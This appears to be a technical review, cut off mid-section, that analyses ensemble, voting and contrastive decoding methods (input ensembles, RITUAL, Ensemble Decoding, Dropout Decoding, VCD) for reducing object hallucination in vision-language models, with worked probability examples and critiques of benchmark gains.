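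| Members | Variance, ρ = 0 | Effective voters, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.67 | Effective voters, ρ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1 | 1.00 s² | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 s² | 5 | 0.736 s² | 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.05 s² | 20 | 0.687 s² | 1.46 |
| Limit | 0 | no limit | 0.67 s² | 1.49 |

Averaging five independent members cuts the variance by 80%, but averaging five members with a pairwise correlation of 0.67 cuts it by only 26%. If each member has variance s² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average cannot fall below ρs², however many members are added. The effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members that would give the same variance, therefore cannot rise above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.67, going from five members to 20 quadruples the computation but raises the effective number by only about 0.1.

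The effective number of 1.36 voters describes the variance of an average, so it shouldn't be used in Condorcet's formula. A majority's accuracy depends on how the errors coincide, which a single correlation doesn't determine. Suppose five voters are each right on about 70% of questions, with a correlation of 0.67 between their correctness. If all five share a single voter's answer on a random 67% of the questions and answer independently on the rest, their majority is right 74.5% of the time. If instead all five are always right on the same 61% of the questions, and each is independently right only 23% of the time on the rest, their majority is right 64.3% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone.

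Kaniovski (2008) reached a similar conclusion in general form. One of his two theorems shows that positive correlation between votes makes a jury less accurate, and that adding members to such a jury can lower its accuracy until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more raises it. The other theorem describes a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on the jury's accuracy. A measured correlation is a reason to expect smaller gains from voting, but it isn't enough to predict how large they will be.

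### Error that varies and bias that members share

The floor in the variance formula has a simple interpretation. Split each member's error into a part that all members share on a given question and a part that varies independently from member to member. Let β² be the variance of the shared part across questions and σ² the variance of the other part. Then s² = β² + σ² and ρ = β²/s², and the formula becomes

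β² + σ²/n

Averaging divides the varying part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. It also doesn't remove a bias that is the same on every question, such as a constant push towards "Yes". Such a bias doesn't appear in this expression, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance.

The bench question shows how averaging can make a hallucination more likely. The margin is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, so a positive margin means a hallucination. Suppose the visible objects alone would give a margin of −1, but the picture shows a park, and the model's expectation that parks have benches adds 1.5 on every copy. Each copy also adds its own normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The margin is then +0.5 on average. A single copy gives "Yes" 69% of the time, the average margin of five copies does so 87% of the time, and that of 25 copies does so 99%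 of the time.

If the park adds only 0.5, the average margin is −0.5. The hallucination appears on 31% of single copies, but averaging reduces this to 13% with five copies and 0.6% with 25. The random error is the same in both cases. Averaging reduces it, so the answer depends more on the model's average preference on this question.

Even a weak shared influence can cancel the benefit of a large group. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model by Boland and colleagues in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 70% of the time when they judge for themselves, and each voter follows the leader 30% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just under half, so a large group repeats the leader's mistake. The group is also right when the leader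 is right, so its accuracy ends up at 70%, the same as the leader's alone, although the correlation between any two followers is only 0.3² = 0.09. A large group can reliably outvote a mistaken leader only if the chance of following stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the accuracy of a voter's own judgment. Here that limit is 28.6%.

In a multimodal model, an expectation based on the scene could act like such a leader. For example, the expectation that a park has benches is often correct, but when it is wrong, it leads many members to make the same mistake.

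### Predictions for input ensembles and model ensembles

An input ensemble runs the same weights on every copy of the input, so the model's learned biases affect every answer. Voting should help most where small shifts in the input change the answer but most of the answers are still correct. Such questions are probably a minority, because the changes in answer are concentrated in certain images. In tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B never changed its answer on 64% of images, and for those a vote returns the original answer whether it is right or wrong.

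The model's flip rate of 7% per copy also limits how much voting can change the answers for the other images. On average, about 1.9 of an image's 27 copies get a changed answer, and overturning the original answer to a two-option question takes 14. Even if the flips were distributed to overturn as many answers as possible, voting could change the answer on at most about 14% of the images. Some of those changes would replace correct answers with wrong ones, so the gain in accuracy is probably much smaller.

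The choice of copies also matters. Sampling several answers from the same image removes only the randomness of sampling. Shifting the image by a few pixels also varies how objects fall across the patches, but every copy still shows the park. A crop around the woman would hide much of the park and might weaken the expectation of a bench, so part of the shared bias would now vary between copies. Such a crop could also cut out a real bench, in which case the copies would no longer be benign.

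Model ensembles can help more because their members may have learned different associations. If one model associates parks with benches and reports a bench that isn't there, two models without that association can outvote it. But running the models separately doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes voters who don't influence one another from voters whose judgments are statistically independent, since shared evidence and ways of thinking can mislead people who have never met. For multimodal models, the shared evidence is the image, which may be blurred or show something that looks like a bench. Similar training data and a common image encoder may also cause shared errors.

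Models also differ in accuracy, which Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less than the strong model alone. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, the best rule for independent voters weights each one according to its accuracy. With the log-odds weights that Bugaud uses, ln(p/(1 − p)), the strong model gets 2.20 and the weaker ones 0.41 each. The two weaker models then can't outvote the strong one even when they agree, so the ensemble is right 90% of the time, the same as the strong model alone.

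## How are altered copies of one input combined into a single answer?

The simplest input ensemble needs only black-box access. The operator makes several benign copies of the input, sends each one to the model as a separate request and takes the most common answer. For the bench question, one copy might shift the photograph by a few pixels, another might brighten it slightly, and a third might ask "Can you see a bench in this picture?" Before counting, the operator needs to tidy the answers so that "No", "no." and "No, there is no bench" count as the same vote. The operator also needs a rule for ties, such as keeping the answer to the original input.

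Self-consistency, a method developed for written reasoning in text-only models, also takes a vote, but it sends the same input every time and relies on sampling to produce different answers. For a one-word answer, this mostly reproduces the result of greedy decoding. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 73%, a vote among nine samples returns "Yes" about 93% of the time, while greedy decoding returns it in a single run. Self-consistency helps more when the model reasons in writing first, because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer and greedy decoding follows only one of them. Altering the input changes the model's probabilities, so a vote over altered copies can overturn a greedy answer even when that answer is a single word.

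Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos compared the two approaches in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), using SmolVLM2-2.2B, an open model with 2.2 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected eight answers per question, either by sampling or by greedy decoding on copies with altered images and wording.

Both kinds of vote lowered the model's mean score, from 43.8 for a single run to 36.4 with resampled answers and 40.9 with altered copies. Most of the drop came from AI2D, which has multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. The score there fell from 68.5 to 3.1 with resampling and 3.6 with altered copies, while random guessing among four options would score 25. When the model itself picked one of the eight sampled answers, it scored 69.2, so the individual answers were probably fine and the error was in reading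 or counting the votes.

On the other eight benchmarks, a single run averages 40.7, voting over resampled answers averages 40.6, and voting over altered copies averages 45.5. Altering the input therefore seems to produce more useful variety than resampling, though part of the five-point gain comes more from the form of the answers than from their content.

Voting works badly for captions because they rarely match. Another option that needs only black-box access is to show the model its own answers and ask it to merge them into one. Merging answers from altered copies scored 46.8 on average, the best result among the methods that combine finished answers. Asking the model to choose the best answer scored 44.6.

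### Averaging at every token

With access to token probabilities, the operator can instead average the copies while the model is still writing. Kaya and colleagues gave all N copies equal weight, so the combined probability of a token w at step j is

p̄ⱼ(w) = (1/N) Σ p(w | imageᵢ, questionᵢ, tokens written so far)

where imageᵢ and questionᵢ belong to copy i. The next token is always the one with the highest average.

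Suppose the model has so far generated "A woman talking on a cell phone" from both the original photograph and one shifted copy, and only three next tokens have non-negligible probability.

| Next token | Original | Shifted copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| while | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.425** |
| full stop | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.300 |

After "A woman talking on a cell phone", the model would continue with "while" if given only the original image, perhaps leading to "while sitting on a bench". Given only the shifted copy, it would end the caption there. Averaging the two predictions selects "in", which was not the top choice for either image, and the model then continues from "A woman talking on a cell phone in" for both. A vote over finished captions could not have produced this sentence, because the model would not have written it from either image alone.

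Kaya and colleagues argue that combining at every token should beat combining finished answers because it corrects errors before the model builds on them. Suppose a model picks the right token with probability p at each of T steps, so the whole answer is right with probability pᵀ. If averaging raises the probability per token to q, the whole answer is right with probability qᵀ. Choosing among N finished answers succeeds with probability at most Npᵀ, even if the chooser always recognises a correct answer. Averaging therefore multiplies the chance of a correct answer by (q/p)ᵀ, which grows exponentially with length, while choosing multiplies it by at most N, whatever the length.

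Answers may have to be long before averaging beats choosing among complete answers. If averaging raises the accuracy per token from 95% to 97%, a 20-token answer is right 54% of the time, whereas a perfect choice among eight independent answers generated without averaging is right 97% of the time. The two methods are equally accurate at about 100 tokens. In these experiments a single run wrote fewer than nine tokens on average, so the argument cannot explain the results. It also assumes that averaging improves every token, which may not be true when the copies share a bias.

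The measured difference is small when one benchmark, AI2D, is excluded. Averaging eight copies scored 47.9 on all nine benchmarks, against 40.9 for a vote over altered copies, but without AI2D the vote is slightly ahead, at 45.5 to 45.2. A user with black-box access may therefore lose little accuracy by voting on short answers, provided the software reads the votes correctly.

### Where the gain comes from

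The rise from 43.8 to 47.9 is the main result for token-level averaging. It is very uneven across the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | One run | Eight copies, averaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | questions about charts | 74.2 | 75.6 | +1.4 |
| OCRBench | reading text | 72.9 | 73.4 | +0.5 |
| TextVQA | questions about text in photographs | 73.2 | 72.8 | −0.4 |
| AI2D | science diagrams | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 |
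| MME-RealWorld | multiple-choice questions about real scenes | 27.8 | 31.1 | +3.3 |
| AMBER | yes/no questions | 68.7 | 75.4 | +6.7 |
| COCO Captions | captions | 9.1 | 15.9 | +6.8 |
| OCRVQA | questions about book covers | 0.0 | 11.8 | +11.8 |
| GQA | questions about scenes | 0.0 | 5.8 | +5.8 |

OCRVQA and GQA account for almost half of the total gain. Without them, the mean rises 2.7 points, from 56.3 to 59.0.

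The model probably scored 0.0 on 1,000 questions because it tends to phrase its answers in a way that the scoring rejects. OCRVQA and GQA count an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. Poor image recognition would not easily explain the score, since the same model got 73.2 on TextVQA, which also requires reading, and 68.7 on AMBER's questions about everyday photographs. Idefics 2, another open model, probably has the same problem. It also scored 0.0 on both OCRVQA and GQA, but 72.6 on TextVQA.

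Kaya and colleagues' later tests with 16 copies support this. Changing only the images left both scores at 0.0, while adding typing errors to the questions raised them. If misperception had been the main problem, different views of the image should have corrected at least a few answers.

The printed examples are less clear-cut. In one, averaging changed the author of a book from "Brushy" to "Brush Dance", and in another it changed the object in front of a window from "Blinds" to "Desk". The old and new answers are both short, so averaging changed their content. But we can't tell from two selected examples how often that happened.

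The gain on COCO Captions probably also comes from shorter outputs. The task is scored with ROUGE-L, which compares the output's word sequence with short captions written by people and so penalises long descriptions. In one published example, a single run produced five sentences about a bird on a bench and scored 15.6, while the averaged output had two sentences and scored 45.0. ROUGE-L does not check whether the objects mentioned are in the picture, so a higher score is not evidence of fewer hallucinations.

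Leaving out COCO Captions as well reduces the gain to 2.0 points (64.2 to 66.2), and more than half of that comes from AMBER. ChartQA, OCRBench, TextVQA and AI2D each change by no more than about one standard error.

### Images, wording and the repeated question

Of the nine benchmarks, only AMBER was designed to test for hallucination, so it matters which alterations produced the improvement. The table shows the results with 16 copies.

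| What differs between copies | AMBER | Mean of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one run) | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| Image only | 64.7 | 43.5 |
| Question only | 77.3 | 48.2 |
| Image and question | 75.9 | 48.3 |
| Image and question, without repeating the original question | 60.0 | 45.1 |

Altering only the image worsened the AMBER score by 4.0 points and did not improve the overall mean. Altering only the question gave the best AMBER score of the five. An appendix to the paper reports that altering both beats altering either alone on every benchmark, but the paper's tables contradict this for AMBER and several other benchmarks.

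The image alterations were strong, which may explain the loss. Each copy received three random changes from a list that included rotation by up to 20 degrees, fog, blur and blanked-out patches. A blanked-out patch can hide the object needed to answer the question, and then the copy is no longer benign. A gentler set of changes, combined with altered questions, scored 77.0, still no better than altering the questions alone. Barely visible changes such as a four-pixel shift might do better, but these experiments did not test them separately.

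The question alterations were cruder than paraphrases. Software mistyped letters, split or deleted words, and swapped neighbouring sentences. After each altered question, it added "In other words," and the original question. For example, one copy began "Do es the p igeon sta nd in this image?", followed by the correctly spelled version. One copy in each set contained only the original question.

Removing that repetition lowered TextVQA from 72.4 to 63.9 and AMBER from 75.9 to 60.0, well below a single run. The drop is unsurprising, since some damaged questions had lost their meaning. The mean of 45.1 across all nine benchmarks understates the harm, because GQA rose from 5.5 to 31.2. On the other eight, the version without repetition averages 46.9, compared with 49.3 for a single run and 53.6 for the version with repetition.

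Repeating the question might help the model even without an ensemble. A single run with the question repeated would test this, but none of the ablation tables includes one. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because copies with clean paraphrases written by ChatGPT also ended with the original question and scored only 68.8 on AMBER.

Oddly, typing errors helped more than good paraphrases, perhaps because they changed how the model phrases its replies. In the pigeon example, a single run answered "No, the pigeon is perched on top of the coin return machine", while the averaged answer was "Yes". "Yes" is easier to score, but it is also a different judgement about whether a perched pigeon is standing.

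The 6.7-point accuracy gain on AMBER is weaker evidence of reduced hallucination than it appears, because averaging may have led the model to confirm more true suggestions rather than reject more false ones.

### Cost and transfer to other models

Processing 16 copies in parallel on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor took 4.77 seconds per question, 3.33 times as long as a single run. Peak memory rose by a factor of 1.9, from 4.60 to 8.75 gigabytes. Processing the copies one after another keeps memory nearly constant, but the time grows in proportion to their number. A user billed per request would pay for all 16.

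Kaya and colleagues tried up to 64 copies. The average score peaked at 16 copies, only 0.4 points higher than at eight. Scores on AMBER, OCRVQA and MME-RealWorld levelled off, while those on ChartQA, GQA and COCO Captions peaked and then declined. One would expect a plateau when the copies' errors are strongly correlated. The declines are a little more surprising, and Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger sets include more copies whose meaning has drifted.

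The researchers chose the kinds of alteration and the number of copies using the same nine benchmarks on which they report results. This favours SmolVLM2-2.2B, so other models are a fairer test. The table shows the change in points when the same 16-copy method replaces a single run.

| Model | All nine benchmarks | Without GQA | AMBER alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | +4.5 | +4.3 | +7.2 |
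| SmolVLM2-500M | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| SmolVLM2-256M | +3.2 | +2.8 | +23.8 |
| Ovis2-1B | +0.2 | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| Ovis2-2B | +2.0 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | +0.8 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ovis2-9B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2-1B | +0.6 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

Every model improves on average, as the paper reports, but three of the four Ovis2 models get worse on average without GQA. Their GQA scores rose by 15 to 24 points while most of their other scores barely moved or fell, which again looks like a change in the form of the answers. The large AMBER gain for SmolVLM2-256M also calls for caution, because the model rose from 29.5, far below the score for random guessing, to only 53.3. Ovis2-9B's gain of 2.5 points is more encouraging because it started from a strong 87.3, but the gain is less than two standard errors if its standard error is similar to SmolVLM2's.

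Operators who have the model's weights can also fine-tune it on the averaged answer, treating that answer as correct, and then restore the original weights after each question. This raised SmolVLM2-2.2B's mean score from 48.3 to 50.3, but the extra gain came from COCO Captions, GQA and OCRVQA. On the other six benchmarks, the fine-tuned model scored 64.9 on average, below plain averaging (66.6) and close to a single run (64.2).

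### RITUAL

Three other designs give the copies unequal roles. Each adds to or filters the evidence from the original image, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a distorted copy.

Woo, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *RITUAL*, used one randomly transformed copy, which they flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured. At each step the next token comes from

p(w | original) + 3 p(w | transformed copy)

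After rescaling, the original has a quarter of the weight and the copy three quarters.

On POPE's MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.9% on random questions and from 76.2% to 78.8% on adversarial ones. Precision and recall both improved, so the gain did not come simply from answering "No" more often. But the baseline sampled its answers from the model's distribution, and the POPE comparison has no greedy decoding baseline.

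If a system samples a one-word answer from a mixture of two distributions, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of their accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. For RITUAL to reach 88.9% this way, the transformed copies alone would have to score about 90.5%, six points more than the untouched photographs.

That seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed. One possible cause is that the software adds logits instead of probabilities. If the two images gave identical logits, weights of 1 and 3 would multiply every logit by four, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.25. The model would then choose its most probable answer much more often, even if the second image added no information. Comparing RITUAL with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

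The study also shows why one set of transformations does not suit every question. On MME's counting questions, where a single changed answer can move the score by 5 points, a horizontal flip raised the score from 140 to 158, while cropping lowered it to 123. The flip lowered the position score from 120 to 112, and recolouring lowered the colour score from 160 to 143. These losses are expected, because flipping an image can change the correct answer to a question about position, and recolouring can do the same for a question about colour.

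In an extended version, RITUAL+, the model chooses a suitable transformation for each question. This raised POPE accuracy by less than one further point in each of the three settings.

### Ensemble Decoding

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?*, split the image into four overlapping sub-images and ran LLaVA-1.5 on each of them as well as on the full image. Their method, Ensemble Decoding, averages logits:

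z(w) = ½ z₀(w) + ½ [f₁z₁(w) + f₂z₂(w) + f₃z₃(w) + f₄z₄(w)]

Here z₀ comes from the full image and z₁ to z₄ from the sub-images. The weights f add up to 1 and depend on how strongly the model attends to each part of the full image while it chooses the next token. If the next token names something in the lower left corner, the lower left sub-image should count most.

A sub-image gives the model new information as well as another noisy reading of the same input. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a large photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, so an enlarged quarter of it shows small objects in more detail and with fewer distractions around them. In a preliminary test with grids of objects, the model attended to the right object more often when the researchers masked some of the other objects, and less often when they lowered the resolution.

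Ensemble Decoding raised POPE accuracy from 83.5% to 90.1% on random questions and from 76.0% to 82.8% on adversarial ones. The gain depended on attention-based weights, which gave 89.6% on random questions about MSCOCO images, compared with 83.6% for equal weights. Cutting the image into quarters without overlap gave only 86.3%, probably because it split some objects. The method also did poorly on MME's counting questions, perhaps for the same reason.

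In a test of 100 detailed captions, the share with a hallucinated object fell from 51% to 43%. The share of real objects mentioned rose from 75.2% to 82.5%, while the average length hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from shorter captions. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 15.2% to 14.0%. Each caption took 16.4 seconds instead of 5.3. A faster version that uses only the most-attended sub-image took 7.0 seconds and had a similar hallucination rate, but its captions mentioned just 74.0% of the real objects.

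These comparisons also use sampling as the baseline. Ensemble Decoding removes unlikely tokens before it samples, which makes its output less random, and Cho and colleagues found that this step improved accuracy. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lower randomness rather than the sub-images. The method needs access to the model's attention and works only with models whose image vectors keep their positions in the picture.

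### Dropout Decoding

*From Uncertainty to Trust* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) hides some of the image vectors from the language model and leaves the pixels unchanged. To choose which vectors to hide, the method passes each one through the language model and its output layer, which gives a distribution over words. It then measures how much that distribution differs from the average distribution across all vectors, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

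Vectors with more unusual distributions are more likely to be masked. In one copy, the probability rises from 10% for the most ordinary vector to 40% for the most unusual, and in the other two copies it rises to 60% and 80%. Each copy yields a prediction for the next token, and the majority prediction is used. If all three predictions differ, the one from the least masked copy is used.

Fang and colleagues argue that misreading the most distinctive parts of an image does the most harm, so their method hides the vectors for those parts. They acknowledge that these vectors also carry much of the specific information, such as the word "Berlin" on a map. To limit this loss, the method first predicts the next token from the full image and keeps every vector whose own most likely words include that token. This step roughly doubles the computation.

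The baseline is greedy decoding, which makes the comparison more informative. The figures are the percentage of captions that contain a hallucinated object, with the reported spread.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Dropout Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.2 ± 2.9 | 39.8 ± 2.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 27.9 ± 1.3 | 24.5 ± 1.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 28.8 ± 2.1 | 26.3 ± 2.4 |

The reductions are consistent but small, and for two of the three models they are about the size of the spread. Recall rose slightly for all three models on THRONE, a benchmark that scores free-form descriptions for both invented and missing objects, so the method is unlikely to have worked by leaving objects out.

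With plain greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 42.2% here, close to the 43.0% it reached with Ensemble Decoding in the other study. This suggests that a large part of the drop from 51% could have come from switching off random sampling. It does not prove that the sub-images were useless, because the two studies used different images and perhaps different caption lengths.

RITUAL and Dropout Decoding date from 2024, and all three methods were tested on models that are now old. The ideas behind them are still useful, but the size of the gains may differ on current models.

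### Can the model's confidence pick the best copies?

If some copies are clearer than others, it seems sensible to trust those on which the model is most confident. Kaya and colleagues tried several ways to do this with eight altered copies. The averages below exclude OCRVQA and GQA, where the form of the answer probably has the largest effect on the results.

| How the copies combine at each token | Mean of seven benchmarks |
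|---|---|
| One run, no copies | 56.3 |
| Take the single most confident prediction | 57.3 |
| Majority vote | 58.2 |
| Average, with more weight for confident copies | 58.9 |
| Plain average | 59.0 |

Giving confident copies more weight brought no benefit, and using only the most confident copy lost more than half of the gain. Choosing among finished answers by their total probability did even worse, lowering the AMBER score to 58.9, ten points below a single run. Total probability tends to favour short answers because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, but that probably explains little of the loss on yes/no questions.

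Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, examined the same idea in more detail for image classifiers based on CLIP. These models compare an image with a list of class names and choose the closest match, rather than writing an answer. A common way to improve them is to make 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, keep those with the most confident predictions and average the results. Each crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image, so some miss the object entirely.

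The usual measure of confidence is entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and high when many classes share it. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers find difficult, choosing copies by entropy accounted for 18.9 points of accuracy, so confidence is clearly useful for some purposes. It can, for example, filter out many crops that show only background.

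The researchers then looked at images that the system got wrong even though at least one copy had led to the right class. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors, depending on the dataset, and are the only errors that a better choice among the existing copies could correct. The researchers also calculated how often confidence ranked a correct copy above an incorrect one from the same image. This happened 79% of the time across all images, but only 50% of the time on the correctable errors, no better than chance.

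Sukumar and Thayasiyam checked whether this result was an artefact of how the images were selected. Confident copies often agree, so selecting images on which the average was wrong might favour images on which the confident copies were wrong together. To test this, they split each image's copies into two random halves, used one half to identify the correctable errors and tested confidence on the other. The result stayed at 50%, and was the same with a second image encoder.

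On these images, choosing by confidence gave an accuracy of 20.2%, compared with 17.2% for a random choice and 84.0% for a selector given the correct answers. The 84.0% is a generous upper limit, because with dozens of crops the model may predict the right class on a few by luck. Even so, choosing by confidence closed less than a twentieth of the gap between a random choice and that limit.

Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, regardless of which answer is more likely. On a yes/no question, a model that gives "Yes" 90% for one copy and "No" 90% for another has the same entropy on both. If the model confidently predicts a bench in every park, ranking copies by confidence may put the hallucinated answers first.

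Crop size was slightly more useful. Ranking copies by a combination of confidence and the share of the image they contain raised average accuracy across 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14 of them. The researchers tuned two settings for the new rule and none for the old one, so part of this gain may come from tuning. They tested and rejected two explanations for the effect of crop size, and have no other explanation.

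These results come from classifiers, and a multimodal model that answers a specific question may behave differently. Its attention can also indicate which part of the image matters for that question, and Ensemble Decoding uses this information. Still, the results for SmolVLM2 are consistent with the audit. Until someone shows that a confidence score helps on the model and task at hand, equal weights seem the safer default for whole-image copies, and it makes more sense to focus on checking that each alteration is harmless for the question.

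## Does subtracting a distorted copy of the image reduce hallucination?

Averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes on every copy of the input, such as mentioning a bench that isn't in the image because parks usually have them. Contrastive decoding is meant to correct this kind of error. It runs the model a second time on an input that hides much of the visual evidence, so the scores from that run should reflect only associations the model learned in training. Subtracting these scores from the original ones should leave what the image supports.

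*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the version that most later work builds on. VCD adds random noise to the second copy of the image. In one example, with an image of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to hallucinate objects that are common in the MSCOCO dataset, or that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

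### The formula and the limit on candidate tokens

At each step, VCD gives token w the score

(1 + α) · z(w | original) − α · z(w | distorted)

where z is the logit and α sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues used α = 1, which doubles the original logits and subtracts the distorted ones. The table applies this to invented logits for the banana's colour.

| Token | Original logit | Noisy logit | Contrast | Probability before | Probability after |
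|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| black | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| purple | −3.0 | −9.0 | 3.0 | 0.4% | 43.0% |

The contrast corrects "yellow" to "black", but it also makes "purple" a serious candidate, only because noise lowered its tiny score further. To prevent this, VCD applies an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its original probability is at least β times that of the most probable token. With the usual β = 0.1, the threshold here is 5.5%, so "purple" is removed and "black" ends up with a probability of 83%.

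Averaging the two original distributions would instead have raised "yellow" to 71%. Averaging gives every copy a positive weight, as evidence about the right answer, whereas VCD gives the noisy copy a negative weight, as evidence about the model's bias. Subtracting also increases random error. If the errors in the two logits are independent and equally large, averaging halves the variance, while the subtraction multiplies it by 2² + 1² = 5.

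The method could correct the answer to the earlier bench question, where the park added 1.5 to a margin of −1 and the model wrongly answered "Yes" at +0.5. If noise hides the objects but leaves the model's expectation of a bench intact, the noisy margin is +1.5. The contrast is then 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer becomes "No". This works only if the noisy image pushes the model towards "Yes".

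Two related methods produce the distorted scores differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading role instruction before the question. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image vectors that receive the least attention.

Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL and reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE and an 18% improvement on MME. When Bendre and colleagues ran SID on LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object also fell, from 57.4% to 51.8%. In both cases, the baseline sampled its answers at random.

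### Two other explanations for the POPE gains

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traced the POPE gains to two causes that do not require better visual perception. The first is a general shift towards answering "Yes". The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results with greedy decoding on two parts of POPE, where "Yes" is the correct answer to 50% of the questions.

| Questions and measure | Plain greedy decoding | VCD | SID | Noisy image alone |
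|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random: accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 76.7% |
| MSCOCO, random: share of "Yes" | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 28.2% |
| GQA, adversarial: accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% | 71.5% |
| GQA, adversarial: share of "Yes" | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% | 41.3% |

The noisy image makes the model answer "No" more often, so subtracting the scores from that image pushes answers towards "Yes". This helps on the MSCOCO questions, where the model said "Yes" too rarely, and hurts on the GQA questions, where it already said "Yes" too often. In the bench example, a noisy margin of −1.5 would turn the original +0.5 into +2.5 and make the hallucination more certain.

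If this explanation is right, any push towards "Yes" should work about as well as VCD. Yin and colleagues tried adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and separately forced a "Yes" whenever "Yes" and "No" had similar probabilities. These crude changes reached 87.6% and 89.6% accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions, compared with 88.6% for VCD. Averaged over the random, popular and adversarial MSCOCO questions, VCD's accuracy was 85.6%, practically the same as the 85.5% for greedy decoding.

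The other cause is the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling less random. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that is not in the image. Plain sampling therefore hallucinates the phone about one time in eleven. Because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, the constraint removes "Yes", and the model always answers correctly even without any contrast.

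To isolate this effect, Yin and colleagues added only the constraint to ordinary sampling on GQA images. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three kinds of question, compared with 0.9 for ICD, 1.2 for SID and 2.0 for VCD. The constraint therefore explains about two thirds of VCD's gain here, not "nearly all" of it as the paper claims. The rest may also come from reduced randomness, since doubling the original logits can sharpen the distribution further.

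### Does the correction depend on what the image shows?

A useful correction should lower "Yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure the margin between "Yes" and "No" for both the original input and the distorted one. The difference between these margins is the shift that the contrast adds.

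They then compared about 260 hallucinations with 3,453 correct answers, all from questions the model answered with "Yes". Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination.

| Method | AUC at the last layer | Mean shift on hallucinations | Mean shift on correct answers |
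|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's confidence interval includes 0.5, and VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". The test seems sensitive enough, since an artificial shift designed to target hallucinations scored 0.885. The necessary information was also available inside the model, since a simple classifier trained on its activations could detect from layer 8 onwards whether the object was present. But VCD's shift stayed near zero until about layer 12, peaked at layer 19, and did not track hallucination at any layer.

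For SID, the evidence does not support the paper's stronger claim that the correction is unrelated to hallucination, because an AUC of 0.691 is clearly above chance. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift, but that percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "Yes" answers are hallucinations. If half of those answers were hallucinations, the same AUC would correspond to roughly 11%, assuming normal distributions.

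The researchers replaced each method's shifts with their average, adding the same amount for every question. This constant improved the answers more than SID's signal did. Plain greedy decoding scored 85.5% on the same questions.

| Method | Accuracy with its own shifts | Accuracy with the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

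The average contains no information about any particular image, yet it worked better for VCD and SID. The best constant reached 86.9%, but the researchers found it by trying values on the test questions, which slightly inflates its score.

### Captions, greedy decoding and noise

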